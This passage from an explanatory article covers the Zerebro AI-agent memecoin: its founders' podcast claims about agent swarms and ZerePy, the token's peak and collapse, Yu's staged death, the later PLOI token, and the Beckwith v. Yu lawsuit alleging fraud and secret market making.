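Yu also explained Zerebro to the public, and the plaintiff in *Beckwith v. Yu* calls Yu the project's "principal spokesperson". Yu discussed Zerebro at length on two podcasts while the token was near its height, appearing alone on blocmates on December 7, 2024, and with Cortes on Bankless on January 8, 2025.

### Plans, swarms and predictions

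The blocmates interview covered Yu's plans for Zerebro and its token, music collaborations, and whether AI memecoins still had a future. blocmates also advertised "a huge alpha leak" about ZerePy, using crypto slang for information that gives a trader an advantage. ZerePy was already public knowledge, so the leak was presumably some detail of the coming release. Many listeners evidently cared about the software because news of it could move the token's price. That put Yu in an awkward position, since any remark about unfinished work could also advertise the token.

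Both interviews discussed swarms, groups of agents that share a task. For example, one agent might follow the news while a second writes posts and a third handles payments. Each agent can then have simpler instructions, but a mistake by one can spread to the rest. The sponsored Blockworks article listed a planned family of models for "cooperative, high-utility applications", which would presumably have suited swarms, and another with human-like personalities and humour. *ZerePy* later included a connection to Echochambers, a service where agents chat with one another rather than divide up work.

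According to Bankless's published timestamps, the episode's segment on why swarms matter lasted 77 seconds, while the longest segment, on the token's history and uses, lasted nearly 12 minutes. Another segment was called "How to Give AI Agents Goals", which suggests the speakers expected people to supply the goals.

Yu took a middle position on open and closed code. ZerePy was free to copy, but Yu told Bankless that people would "plug in their agents" to the planned API, presumably to use Zerebro's fine-tuned model. Customers of such a service can't inspect the model or keep a copy, and the owner can switch the service off.

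In the same interview, Cortes also described a tool that would turn written instructions into blockchain transactions. If a user typed "swap 2 SOL for Zerebro", a language model would extract the amount and the two tokens, and ordinary code would build the transaction. Max Huber's work on ZerePy had a similar aim. The danger is that the model might extract 20 instead of 2, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction on Solana.

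*Beckwith v. Yu* quotes both remarks as examples of how the founders made the project look legitimate. But Yu said "we'll be making that public", and Cortes said the team was still "designing this". A failed plan is fraud only if the speaker never meant to carry it out or knew it was impossible. The quotations are therefore weaker evidence for the plaintiff than Yu's claims about what the agent could already do.

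The Bankless episode also had segments on what agents would do by the end of 2025 and in 2026, and on whether they would break away from crypto. The show notes don't attribute a prediction to either founder. The last question mattered most for Zerebro's token, which depended on agents staying connected to crypto because someone who wants a useful agent has no obvious need for a memecoin.

### The token's peak and fall

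Yu made a more specific claim about the token in the December 29, 2024 post announcing Zentients. According to Coinlive's paraphrase, Yu called the token unusual because all of it was already in circulation. This normally means that no locked or unissued tokens could later enter the market, though the public doesn't necessarily hold them all. According to *Beckwith v. Yu*, the founders had acquired about 17% of the supply. Yu's statement could be accurate and still reassure buyers too much, because founders who sell a large holding can push the price down just as new tokens would.

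The token peaked in January 2025. Decrypt put its highest market capitalization at about $784 million, while Cointelegraph gave nearly $660 million in a correction. The lower figure seems too low, because Yellow reported a price of $0.684 after the Zentients announcement, which values a billion tokens at $684 million. Cointelegraph may have used a daily figure that missed a brief high.

Within a month of its peak, the token had lost over 90% of its value. By December 29, 2025, the loss was about 96%, according to *Zerebro ($ZEREBRO) Losses Under Investigation* (2025), a press release from Burwick Law, the firm that later sued the founders. Based on the two published peaks, the token's market capitalization was then roughly $26 million to $31 million. Most of the loss had therefore occurred by February 2025, about five months before development of ZerePy ended.

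The plaintiff attributes the collapse to missing technology and to the founders withdrawing their support for the price. Both could have contributed, but the complaint doesn't compare Zerebro with other AI-agent tokens over the same weeks, so it is hard to separate the effect of the founders' conduct from the end of a craze for such tokens.

### May 2025

In May 2025, Yu proposed "legacoins", which Protos described as memecoins meant to preserve a dead person's crypto holdings, and then staged their own death. A post from Yu's account on May 6 announced that an automatic trigger had launched a token called LLJEFFY. The token's market capitalization reached about $105 million, according to Decrypt, and it then lost more than 99% of its value, according to the complaint. CryptoSlate reported that the San Francisco Standard found Yu alive on May 7. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Founder of Zerebro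 token fakes his death, promotes new "legacy" coin* reported observers' estimates that wallets attributed to Yu had sold about $1.3 million in Zerebro tokens, and Protos later put the figure at $1.4 million. Daniele Sestagalli, who ran the crypto project Wonderland, published an unverified letter, supposedly from Yu, that admitted the hoax and blamed harassment, blackmail and threats.

### "Physical Limits of Intelligence"

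Yu returned in late 2025 with a manifesto, "Physical Limits of Intelligence", and a token named after its initials, PLOI. The manifesto argued that AI would merge with humans rather than reach human-level intelligence. This was a marked change from the promotion of Zerebro, which the sponsored Blockworks article had presented as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

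Few people would dispute that AI progress has physical limits, but they disagree about how high those limits are. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* considers what would happen if AI sped up improvements in software, chip design and chip production, and predicts that each kind of progress would eventually level off. Human brains are physical objects, so physics allows human-level intelligence in some form. An argument from physics would support Yu's forecast only if it gave a reason why computers in particular must stop short of that level.

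The forecast already looks doubtful, because by late 2026 AI models outperformed most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming. It can hold only if "human-level" is defined strictly, for example as matching people at every kind of task. The prediction about merging is separate, since people might connect themselves closely to AI whether or not it had overtaken them.

PLOI's publicity doesn't fit the manifesto very well. The description on FXEmpire's price page, *PLOI*, calls it a research organisation studying what AI can do "when constraints are removed". It also lists two related projects: Little Humans, a series of models trained to communicate like people, and O Media, which combines a new blockchain with "post-AGI social media". Building a social network for the period after AGI seems inconsistent with expecting AI to fall short of human level. The description also puts Zerebro's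 market capitalization at more than $800 million, higher than either published peak.

The token was tiny by Zerebro's standards. FXEmpire listed it at about $0.00009 on May 10, 2026. Its address has the ending that pump.fun gives its tokens, and if it had the site's standard supply of one billion, its market capitalization was about $90,000.

According to *Beckwith v. Yu*, Yu promoted PLOI with a screenshot from Streamflow, a service that locks tokens so their holder can't sell them before a set date. The screenshot was a sensible response to fears of insider selling, but a lock covers only the tokens placed in it.

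### The lawsuit

On December 29, 2025, Burwick Law announced that it was looking into buyers' losses. On February 9, 2026, the firm filed *Beckwith v. Yu* against Yu and Cortes in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, on behalf of Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian who bought the token. Beckwith asked to represent everyone who acquired the token between its launch and the filing date and lost money because of the alleged conduct. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* summarises a Law.com report on the complaint, so it does not independently support the allegations.

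The complaint alleges fraud, negligent misrepresentation, breach of contract, unjust enrichment, deceptive business practices and false advertising. The last two claims rest on New York consumer law and cover only buyers who lived in that state. Burwick Law said it would add a New York resident to represent them. None of the six claims depends on the token being a security, such as a company share, so the plaintiff avoids a long-running legal argument about crypto.

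To prove fraud, the plaintiff must show that the founders knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored the truth. Negligent misrepresentation requires showing only that they failed to take reasonable care, but New York courts usually also expect a special relationship between the two sides, which is hard to show between founders and strangers on an exchange. The contract claim treats the project's paper, website and public statements as terms that buyers accepted, which also looks difficult to prove because many buyers got their tokens from other traders.

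Much of the case depends on why people bought the token. The plaintiff says buyers believed they were supporting real AI infrastructure and would not have bought had they known the truth. The founders could reply that this was a memecoin from pump.fun and that many buyers just hoped its price would rise. Yu's paper on hyperstition might help either side, since it openly stated that stories drove the price but also suggests that Yu understood the value of a good story.

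#### The alleged trading scheme

The second half of the case concerns trading, and much of it rests on public blockchain records. The plaintiff alleges that the founders secretly acted as market makers for their own token. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell an asset so that others can trade it easily. This is a common and often legitimate business, but the plaintiff objects to the secrecy and alleges that some of the activity was wash trading, in which one party trades with itself to make a market look busy.

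According to the complaint, the wallet that created the token sent about 130 million tokens to four others, including 70 million to a single wallet on October 28, 2024. On November 25, about 230,000 of those 70 million passed through a chain of wallets, and the last one sent exactly 22,991 to each of ten more. All ten then traded heavily on Raydium and sent their proceeds to the same place by December 6. This is good evidence that one person, company or program ran the ten wallets, but weaker evidence of who it was, because a hired trading firm could have done the same.

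The alleged profits are harder to believe. The plaintiff says each of the ten wallets made about $200,000 in those 11 days, but 22,991 tokens would have been worth only about $18,000 even at the January peak, using Decrypt's figure. The wallets may have had other money to trade with, or the $200,000 may be total sales rather than profit. The main text of the complaint doesn't explain the gap.

Burwick Law, the plaintiff's law firm, says it traced more than $12 million from the network of wallets to exchanges and to services that move or hide funds. Its estimate that the founders took about $50 million in total is less certain, because it adds smaller transfers and activity the firm could not fully see. That total is possible, since 17% of the supply was worth well over $100 million on paper at the peak, but it is an estimate by lawyers for one side. Even the $12 million is a measure of money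 moved, which can include money the traders had put in themselves.

#### Yu and Cortes

The plaintiff usually treats the founders as a unit, though the evidence against them differs. The ten wallets sent their proceeds to a wallet labeled "Agustin Offboarding Wallet 3" in the complaint. The plaintiff says Cortes had publicly identified this wallet as the development team's. If he did, the wallet is more directly connected to him than to Yu. The label itself proves little, because the plaintiff doesn't say who chose it.

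Yu publicly blamed Cortes. In a post reproduced in the complaint, Yu offered testimony that Cortes had used certain wallets belonging to Blorm. The plaintiff says Yu also attributed wallets in the network to "third-party hackers", which would contradict the first explanation if both concerned the same wallets.

To tie both founders to the network, the plaintiff points out that some of its wallets later appeared in transactions involving PLOI and Blormmy, a project associated with Cortes. But a wallet can trade a token without belonging to the person who made it. Proof that Yu held the key to the wallet that created Zerebro's token would be stronger evidence against them. The complaint doesn't say which founder had that key.

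The plaintiff also presents the events of May 2025 as a sign of guilt and an attempt to distract from the collapse. Those events happened about three months after the token had lost most of its value, so they cannot explain earlier buyers' losses. They are stronger evidence about Yu's credibility than about what the software could do in 2024.

Beckwith asked for a jury trial, damages, the return of the founders' gains and a full account of every wallet they had used, which could settle who controlled each one. The complaint's claims are allegations, made before the defendants had a chance to answer them in court.

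In February 2026, Protos reported online claims that Yu had died but could not confirm them.
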